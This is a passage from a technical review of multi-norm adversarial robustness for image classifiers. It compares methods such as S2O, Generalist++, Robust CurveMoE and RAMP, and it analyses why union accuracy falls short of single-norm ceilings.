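They therefore add λ times the average of d(x) to the training loss, estimating d(x) with a single step of whichever attack the network is currently training on. A small bound doesn't guarantee high robustness, since a network with constant outputs would satisfy it perfectly, so robustness must still come mostly from the ordinary adversarial loss.

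The penalty raised union accuracy over ℓ2 attacks, spatial warping and colour changes by 5.48 points when these attacks were introduced one after another. In separate fine-tuning experiments, it raised accuracy by as much as 7.85 points. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise took less compute and helped in initial training, but it didn't preserve earlier robustness during fine-tuning. The penalty's gains are larger than RAMP's, but none of the 12 attack types was ℓ1, so these experiments didn't test whether it would ease the conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

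### Regularising the weights

*S2O* adds a penalty that is not specific to any ℓp norm. Its theory treats the network's weights as random variables and bounds how much lower robustness to ℓ2 perturbations can be on new images than on the training images. The bound is tighter when the weights are less correlated.

Computing the correlations between all the weights is impractical, so the method estimates them from the activations, the outputs of the network's hidden units. It averages the products of every pair of activations, inverts the resulting matrix and rescales it so that the diagonal entries are 1. With A for this matrix on unaltered images and A′ for the one on attacked images, the training loss becomes:

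adversarial loss + α · ( ‖A‖F² + ‖A′‖F² )

Here ‖·‖F² is the sum of the squared entries. For two hidden units, A has ones on its diagonal and r in both other entries, so the penalty is 2 + 2r². It is 2.72 when r is 0.6 and falls to 2 when the units are uncorrelated (r = 0). In practice the method applies the penalty only to the last layer, and it makes each pass about 20% slower.

Adding S2O to RAMP raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at a smaller ℓ∞ radius and from 37.1% to 37.5% at a larger ℓ2 radius. *S2O* doesn't report the spread between runs for these results, and it gives no results at the usual radii. RAMP's own runs varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points at those radii, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be noise.

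Its single-norm results also call for some caution. In ℓ∞ training, α = 0.3 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 54.2% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%. The experiments with RAMP use the same α but test with AutoAttack, so they don't share this weakness. Smaller values of α improved accuracy under both attacks by one to two points, which suggests that the method can help when tuned, but mainly by reducing overfitting.

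### Averaging specialist networks

*Generalist++* trains a separate network for each norm and combines their parameters as it goes along. In its two-norm version, one network trains against ℓ∞ and the other against ℓ2. After every update, a global network moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two:

θg ← 0.999·θg + 0.001·( γ·θ∞ + (1 − γ)·θ2 )

From the 75th pass on, both specialists periodically restart from the global network, which stops them from drifting too far apart to average. The result resembles a model soup, except that the averaging happens during training.

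*Generalist++* reports "union" figures on CIFAR-10 of 55.67% for a ResNet-18 and 60.68% for a WideResNet-32-10, but these are averages over ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so they can't be compared with RAMP's union accuracies. The ResNet-18 has 46.24% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 65.09% under ℓ2, so its true union accuracy over those two norms can't exceed 46.24%. For the WideResNet, the limit is 53.29%. Both limits could be much lower if ℓ1 were included, but *Generalist++* reports no ℓ1 tests.

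Using the mean also changes the ranking. On the ResNet-18, the new method beats its RAMP baseline by 3.7 points in mean accuracy, but RAMP has higher ℓ∞ accuracy (48.32%) and therefore a higher upper bound on union accuracy. On the WideResNet, the new method leads under both norms.

The baselines look weak. The E-AT ResNet-18 in this comparison reaches 35.0% under ℓ∞ and 55.7% under ℓ2, whereas Croce and Hein's reached 42.7% and 67.5% at nearly the same radii. The method still seems to improve the balance between ℓ∞ and ℓ2, which is the easier part of the problem.

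### Routing images to experts

Averaging forces all the specialists into one set of parameters. *Robust CurveMoE* keeps several and chooses between them for each image. This design is a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers exist in several versions and a small component called a router selects one. The construction has six steps:

1. Train one network against ℓ1 and another against ℓ∞, with parameters θ1 and θ∞.
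2. Connect them with a curve of networks, θ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ1 + 2t(1 − t)·ω + t²·θ∞, where t runs from 0 to 1. Train only the bend ω, by running MSD on networks at random points of the curve.
3. Test networks along the curve and keep those whose accuracy in their worst norm is within 2 points of the best one's.
4. From these, pick the most accurate network on unaltered images and the most accurate under each of the three norms. These are the four experts.
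5. Find the three layers most sensitive to attacks and include all four experts' versions of them, each with its own router. Share the remaining layers.
6. Fine-tune the experts and routers on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the MSD loss.

With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 at the usual radii, a method that uses a single network from such a curve reached 15.86% union accuracy, only 0.7 points above MSD. Routing among several networks therefore appears to account for most of the 3.0-point lead over MSD. Extending the experts to five layers raised union accuracy from 18.23% to 19.45%. The paper doesn't compare the method with MAX, E-AT or RAMP.

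Routing creates a new vulnerability because an ℓ∞ attack might push an image towards the expert chosen for ℓ1 robustness and then fool that expert. Since the router selects a single expert, a small change to the image usually doesn't affect its choice, so gradients give an ordinary attack little information about how to switch experts.

*Robust CurveMoE* does test this, with an ℓ∞ attack that tries both to send the image to the ℓ1 expert and to make that expert misclassify it:

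| Dataset | Allowed gap in step 3 | Standard ℓ∞ attack | Attack aimed at the router and ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 19.71 | 14.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 22.29 | 9.74 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 41.96 | 38.18 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 47.53 | 15.67 |

Allowing more specialised experts raises the network's measured accuracy under the standard attack but greatly lowers it under the targeted one. This is a good reason to exclude extreme specialists, but it also undermines the main result, because the published union accuracies don't include the targeted attack, even though its perturbations lie within the same ℓ∞ ball.

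The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether the 14.58% describes the predictions of the whole network. If it does, the true union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most that, below the 15.21% measured for MSD, which has no router to attack. On ImageNet-100 the limit would be 38.18%, still above MSD's 35.84%. The reverse attack, an ℓ1 perturbation that steers images to the ℓ∞ expert, is untested. It could be more damaging, because ℓ∞-trained networks usually have little ℓ1 robustness.

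### The highest union accuracy so far

The highest published union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii (ε1 = 12, ε2 = 0.5 and ε∞ = 8/255) still appears to be the 53.3% that Jiang and Singh reported in 2024, measured with AutoAttack under all three norms. They used RAMP to fine-tune a WideResNet-70-16 that had already been trained against ℓ∞ with extra data, and the fine-tuning also used 500,000 additional images. The network classifies 90.6% of unaltered images correctly.

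The much smaller second WideResNet-28-10 reaches 52.9%. The difference is within the sampling error of about half a point for 10,000 test images, and the smaller model's passes take a fifth as long.

The three later methods can't be compared with this record, because their results are for other radii, for other datasets or without ℓ1 attacks. ℓ∞ training has since improved. The WideResNet-70-16 had an ℓ∞ accuracy of about 66% before fine-tuning, while the best of the ten models tested in *Auto-ART* has 71.07%. Fine-tuning one of these newer networks with RAMP might raise the record, though stronger ℓ∞ networks have tended to lose more of their ℓ∞ accuracy when they gain ℓ1 robustness.

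## How much of the lost robustness is unavoidable

Measuring how much robustness a network loses by resisting several norms requires knowing what it could reach if the norms didn't conflict. Tramèr and Boneh calculate this ceiling by supposing that one model matches the best single-norm model under every norm. Its union accuracy could then be no higher than the lowest of those single-norm accuracies. Their best CIFAR-10 models had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, so the ceiling is 66.2%.

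A model that withstands one attack on 71.0% of images and another on 66.2% can withstand both on at most 66.2%, and it reaches that limit only if the same images are hard under both norms. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would withstand both attacks on only 0.710 × 0.662 = 47.0% of images. Tramèr and Boneh's multi-norm model reached 61.1%, so the hard images are roughly the same under both norms. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation.

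Better single-norm training would raise the ceiling, so it is not a mathematical limit. The table compares the ceiling with the union accuracy that multi-norm training reached. The gaps are differences between figures in published tables.

| Network | Hardest norm | Ceiling | Union reached | Gap | Lost under the hardest norm | Lost to other norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | ℓ2 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 19.4 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
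| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, small radii | ℓ1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.0 | 47.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6 | 51.2 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | ℓ1 | 33.9 | 26.7 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

The first two rows come from Tramèr and Boneh and the rest from Croce and Hein. The first four networks were trained from scratch with MAX. The WideResNet-70-16 had only three epochs of E-AT and the XCiT-S only one, so their gaps may partly reflect short training.

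The last two columns split each gap into two parts. On the ResNet-18, for example, ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 45.7%, and another 1.7% of images withstood the ℓ∞ attack but failed under ℓ1 or ℓ2. Most of each gap is the drop in accuracy under the hardest norm, and that drop doesn't depend on the assumption about shared hard images.

The shortfall also appears in average accuracy, which doesn't depend on that assumption. On CIFAR-10 at small radii, the MAX model averaged 64.1%, whereas matching both single-norm models would have given 68.6%.

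The gap can also understate the loss, because a model could reach the ceiling and still have lost a good deal of robustness under the easier norms. The ResNet-18's ℓ1 accuracy is 10.9 points lower with MAX than with ℓ1 training, but the ceiling leaves out most of this drop because ℓ∞ is the hardest norm.

Later methods have narrowed most of the gaps. Jiang and Singh's RAMP reduces them to about 3 points for the ResNet-18, 12 for the WideResNet-70-16 and 5 for the XCiT-S. On MNIST, Croce and Hein's best run reached 57.5% with a different small network, whose ceiling was about 71%.

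### Incompatible features

Perhaps the features that resist ℓ1 attacks differ from those that resist ℓ∞ attacks, and a network can't rely fully on both. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this happens on their artificial task and suggest that a similar conflict may underlie the results on real images. Their CIFAR-10 models trained on several attacks reached 100% training accuracy, and they guess that the models memorised images because the training couldn't produce features robust to both attacks.

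The artificial task's complete conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness can't hold on CIFAR-10. In the theorem, the accuracies under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ add up to at most 100%. The fine-tuned WideResNet-70-16 has 58.3% under ℓ1 and 54.3% under ℓ∞, a sum of 112.6%, and the sum for Tramèr and Boneh's MAX model is 128.2% at smaller radii. Stronger attacks would reduce these sums, but they would have to lower the first by more than 12 points to bring it within the theorem's limit.

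Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks may still conflict on some images, where the cues that survive an ℓ1 attack indicate one class, the cues that survive an ℓ∞ attack indicate another, and no other kind of cue resolves the disagreement. People can presumably still recognise most of these images, so any such conflict would lie in the features that current networks learn.

### Failed optimisation

Training may also fail to find a better network when one exists. Tramèr and Boneh describe a case where such a network is easy to construct, although it involves rotations and translations instead of a second ℓp norm. Rotating or translating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so the network could send images with black edges to a model trained against rotations and translations, and the rest to an ℓ∞-trained model.

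This combination would match both specialists, for an average accuracy of about 77%. AVG training reached only 73.0%, even though it targets average accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that this gap may reflect a limitation of adversarial training. The gap is the clearest evidence that some of the lost robustness is avoidable, though an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbation is harder to detect than a black border.

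On MNIST, gradient masking made the training attacks unreliable, so the 19.4-point gap in the table says little about what is possible.

There is less sign of failed optimisation on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. MAX, MSD, RAMP and the one-step method NCAT all reached between 43.7% and 44.9% in their best versions. If each method were getting stuck somewhere different, one would expect more spread. (They could still share a weakness, since all of them are forms of adversarial training.)

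Longer training helps, but not for long. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT for different numbers of passes:

| Passes | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 50.1 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 44.6 | 50.4 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 43.2 |

Union accuracy is practically flat after the fifth pass. If the WideResNet-70-16 behaved the same way, longer fine-tuning would recover about 2 of the 14.4 points it lost. That is a risky extrapolation from a much smaller network, and nobody has reported training the large one from scratch against several norms.

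### How 21 attacks interfere with one another

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* measured interference between attacks more directly. It fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network for three passes against one attack at a time, then recorded how accuracy changed under the others. It used 21 attacks: the three ℓp attacks, 17 semantic attacks such as fog, blur and elastic warping, and one based on a model of human perception.

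The changes form a matrix whose entries sum to −0.355, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. This total includes each attack's effect on robustness to that same attack, so the losses elsewhere slightly outweighed those gains. If the sum covers all 441 pairs, the average change is a loss of less than 0.1 percentage points, though some pairs gained or lost much more.

In one entry of the matrix, training against the pixel attack lowered accuracy under that same attack. A conflict between attacks can't explain that loss, so at least some of the matrix reflects training that went wrong.

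The paper blames gradient conflict and parameter drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves the parameters too far from where they were robust to earlier attacks. Let R be the average loss under an old attack and a new one, and ψ the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient of the new attack's loss. Fine-tuning on the new attack shouldn't increase R if the parameters move by less than:

2 · ‖∇R‖ · cos ψ / λmax

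Here λmax is the largest curvature of R at the starting point, and ψ must be below 90 degrees. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10, the safe distance is 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees but only 0.017 at 85 degrees. The formula can explain why a network forgets, but because it is a local approximation, it can't show whether a network robust to both attacks exists elsewhere.

The paper's own joint training results suggest that forgetting accounts for much of the interference. Training against a single semantic attack usually reduced ℓp robustness, but training against semantic and ℓp attacks together improved robustness to both. Ten passes of SAT, with one of the 21 attacks sampled for each batch, raised the starting network's average from 31.1% to 53.8% over the three ℓp attacks and from 35.9% to 49.0% over the other 18.

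The semantic attacks also seem to have reduced ℓp robustness only a little. Croce and Hein's SAT network, fine-tuned on the ℓp attacks alone, averaged 53.0% over the three norms. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in length and starting network. Within the 21-attack study, ℓp robustness declined slightly but steadily as the number of semantic attacks grew.

Gradient conflict also seems to explain little of the lost robustness. PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting parts of different attacks' gradients before each update, raised weighted average accuracy over AVG by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. If conflicting gradients caused most of the loss in robustness, PCGrad should have helped more.

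The matrix has several limits as a map of real conflicts:

- Every row depends on a network that started with ℓ∞ robustness. Such a network has ℓp robustness to lose, which may explain why semantic training hurt ℓp robustness more than the reverse.
- Three passes on a single attack measure forgetting together with any true incompatibility.
- The researchers adjusted the strength of the semantic attacks until the starting network's accuracy was mostly between 20% and 60%. Other strengths could change the size or even the sign of an entry.

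A second matrix from a network first trained on fog or warping would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the starting point.

### Too little data or capacity

Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 models reached 100% training accuracy, so they were large enough to fit their training images under both types of attack. Yet the better model withstood both on only 61.1% of test images. The models therefore failed to generalise, a problem that more data often reduces.

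Data isn't necessarily the cause. A network would also have to memorise its training images if no general features resisted both attacks, and the result would look the same.

Comparing the ResNet-18 with the WideResNet-28-10 gives some evidence that limited capacity doesn't explain the gap between union accuracy and its ceiling. With MAX, the larger network's union accuracy was 3.4 points higher and its ceiling was 3.9 points higher, so the gap was about the same. The two networks also used different losses and training schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity.

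Extra data appears to help single-norm training more than multi-norm training, but the comparison is unfair. The public WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra images has an ℓ∞ accuracy of 62.9%, compared with 52.0% for the one trained without them. After E-AT, the model trained with extra images has a union accuracy of 50.1%, only 2.7 points above the 47.4% that MAX reached without extra data. However, Croce and Hein fine-tuned it for only three passes, with half of each batch drawn from 500,000 extra images, so multi-norm training used at most about 150,000 of them.

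Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, examine when a network can fit its training data perfectly and still be robust on new data. This is called benign overfitting. In their model, each example consists of several patches. One patch holds a signal vector μ that depends on the label, and the others hold random noise of standard deviation σ. With d numbers per patch, the signal-to-noise ratio is:

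SNR = ‖μ‖2 / (σ√d)

They prove a guarantee for a simplified two-layer vision transformer trained on N examples. Suppose that N·SNR² is large enough and that the attack's ℓ2 radius τ is small compared with the signal. The training loss under attack then falls almost to zero, and with high probability the error on new attacked examples is at most:

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖2)² )

for some positive constant C. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes four times as many examples to keep N·SNR² the same. The radius matters as well, since an attack half as large as the signal shrinks the exponent to a quarter. Once τ reaches ‖μ‖2, every classifier has an error of at least 25% under attack, however much data it trains on.

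A network with perfect training accuracy may still have learned robust features. Whether more data helps depends on how much of the signal remains after the attack.

The proof is about ℓ2 attacks, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to other norms by rescaling the radius. This works poorly for a union of norms. An ℓ2 ball that contains the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ1 ball needs a radius of 12, or about 3.5 if one counts only changes that keep pixels in range, which is still seven times the usual ℓ2 radius. Rescaling also replaces the differently shaped ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls with a single ℓ2 ball, so the theorem can't describe a conflict between them.

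Their experiments do include attacks in all three norms. They scaled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to the same ℓ2 norm and added varying amounts of noise. They then trained small vision transformers on 1,000 to 6,000 MNIST images or 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single-norm attack, but it rose with more images or less noise, as the theory predicts.

This supports the idea that multi-norm robustness needs a lot of data, but it doesn't show that more data closes the gap, because that also depends on how quickly the matching single-norm accuracies rise. The CIFAR-10 attacks were also mild. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, whose ℓ2 norm is about 30, the same proportions would give radii of roughly 6 for ℓ1, 0.3 for ℓ2 and 0.01 for ℓ∞, which are between a third and three fifths of the usual values.

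### The choice of radii

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the radii. *S2O* compares multi-norm methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at two settings, both with ε1 = 12.

| Radii | Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.5 | E-AT | 73.3 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| | RAMP | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
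| | RAMP with S2O | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 1.5 | E-AT | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| | Tramèr and Boneh's method | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| | RAMP | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| | RAMP with S2O | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

At the smaller ℓ∞ radius, ℓ1 is the hardest norm. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 has an ℓ1 accuracy of 59.5%, which is about the ceiling. RAMP is within 0.4 points of that figure, both with and without S2O. The figures come from different papers, but the difference is too small to count as a gap.

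There is so little conflict at this setting because the whole ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 norm of √3072 × 2/255, or 0.43. Any image that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation therefore also withstands every ℓ∞ one. The ℓ1-trained network already had 64.9% accuracy under ℓ2, so ℓ1 training alone might come close to the same union accuracy.

RAMP's ResNet-18 has about 48% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks at the usual radii, where ε∞ is 8/255, and 59.1% when ε∞ is 2/255. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are the same in both cases, so requiring robustness to ℓ∞ changes four times as large appears to lower ℓ1 accuracy by around 11 points.

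With ε2 = 1.5, ℓ2 is the hardest norm, and E-AT's union accuracy is about 10 points lower than the other methods'. E-AT doesn't train on ℓ2, and the convex hull of its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.61. Its low union accuracy is therefore a weakness of the method at these radii, not evidence that the norms conflict. Calculating the ceiling on union accuracy in this setting would require a network trained only on ℓ2 at radius 1.5.

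Smaller radii don't always mean a smaller gap. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 radii were about half to two thirds the usual size, yet their gap was 5.1 points, compared with 4.1 for Croce and Hein's ResNet-18. They used an older training method and a different network, so both the method and the radii affect the result.

Differences in the radii can explain why one experiment finds a large trade-off and another finds almost none, but not why a network falls short at a particular setting where people would still recognise the images. Failed optimisation is another possible explanation, and the evidence for it is strongest on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, a ResNet-18's current gap of about 3 points could come from limited data, a partial conflict between features, or both. The WideResNet-70-16's gap hasn't been measured well enough to attribute it to any cause yet.

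### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Published comparisons usually change the network, the data and the training schedule together. A better test would fix the radii and train both single-norm and multi-norm networks at every combination of, say, three network sizes and three dataset sizes. All the networks would need the same training attacks and enough passes over the data for robust accuracy to level off. The test would measure the gap between the single-norm and multi-norm networks, since union accuracy alone will probably rise with almost any improvement in training.

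- If data is the bottleneck, the gap should shrink as the dataset grows, even for a network of fixed size.
- If capacity is the bottleneck, small networks should fail to fit the training images under all the attacks, and the gap should shrink as they get larger.
- If optimisation is failing, different starting points or training methods should give clearly different gaps at the same network and dataset size.
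- If the features are incompatible, the gap should level off above zero however much data and capacity one adds.

Repeating the grid with ε∞ between 2/255 and 8/255 would show the value at which the gap appears. The new runs should also record the average shortfall across norms, because the ceiling hides losses under the easier norms.

A gap that levels off could still come from a weakness shared by all adversarial training. Applying Bhagoji and colleagues' pairing method to the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls would partly check this without a trained network. If the method could pair very few images from different classes, overlap between the classes probably would not explain the remaining gap.
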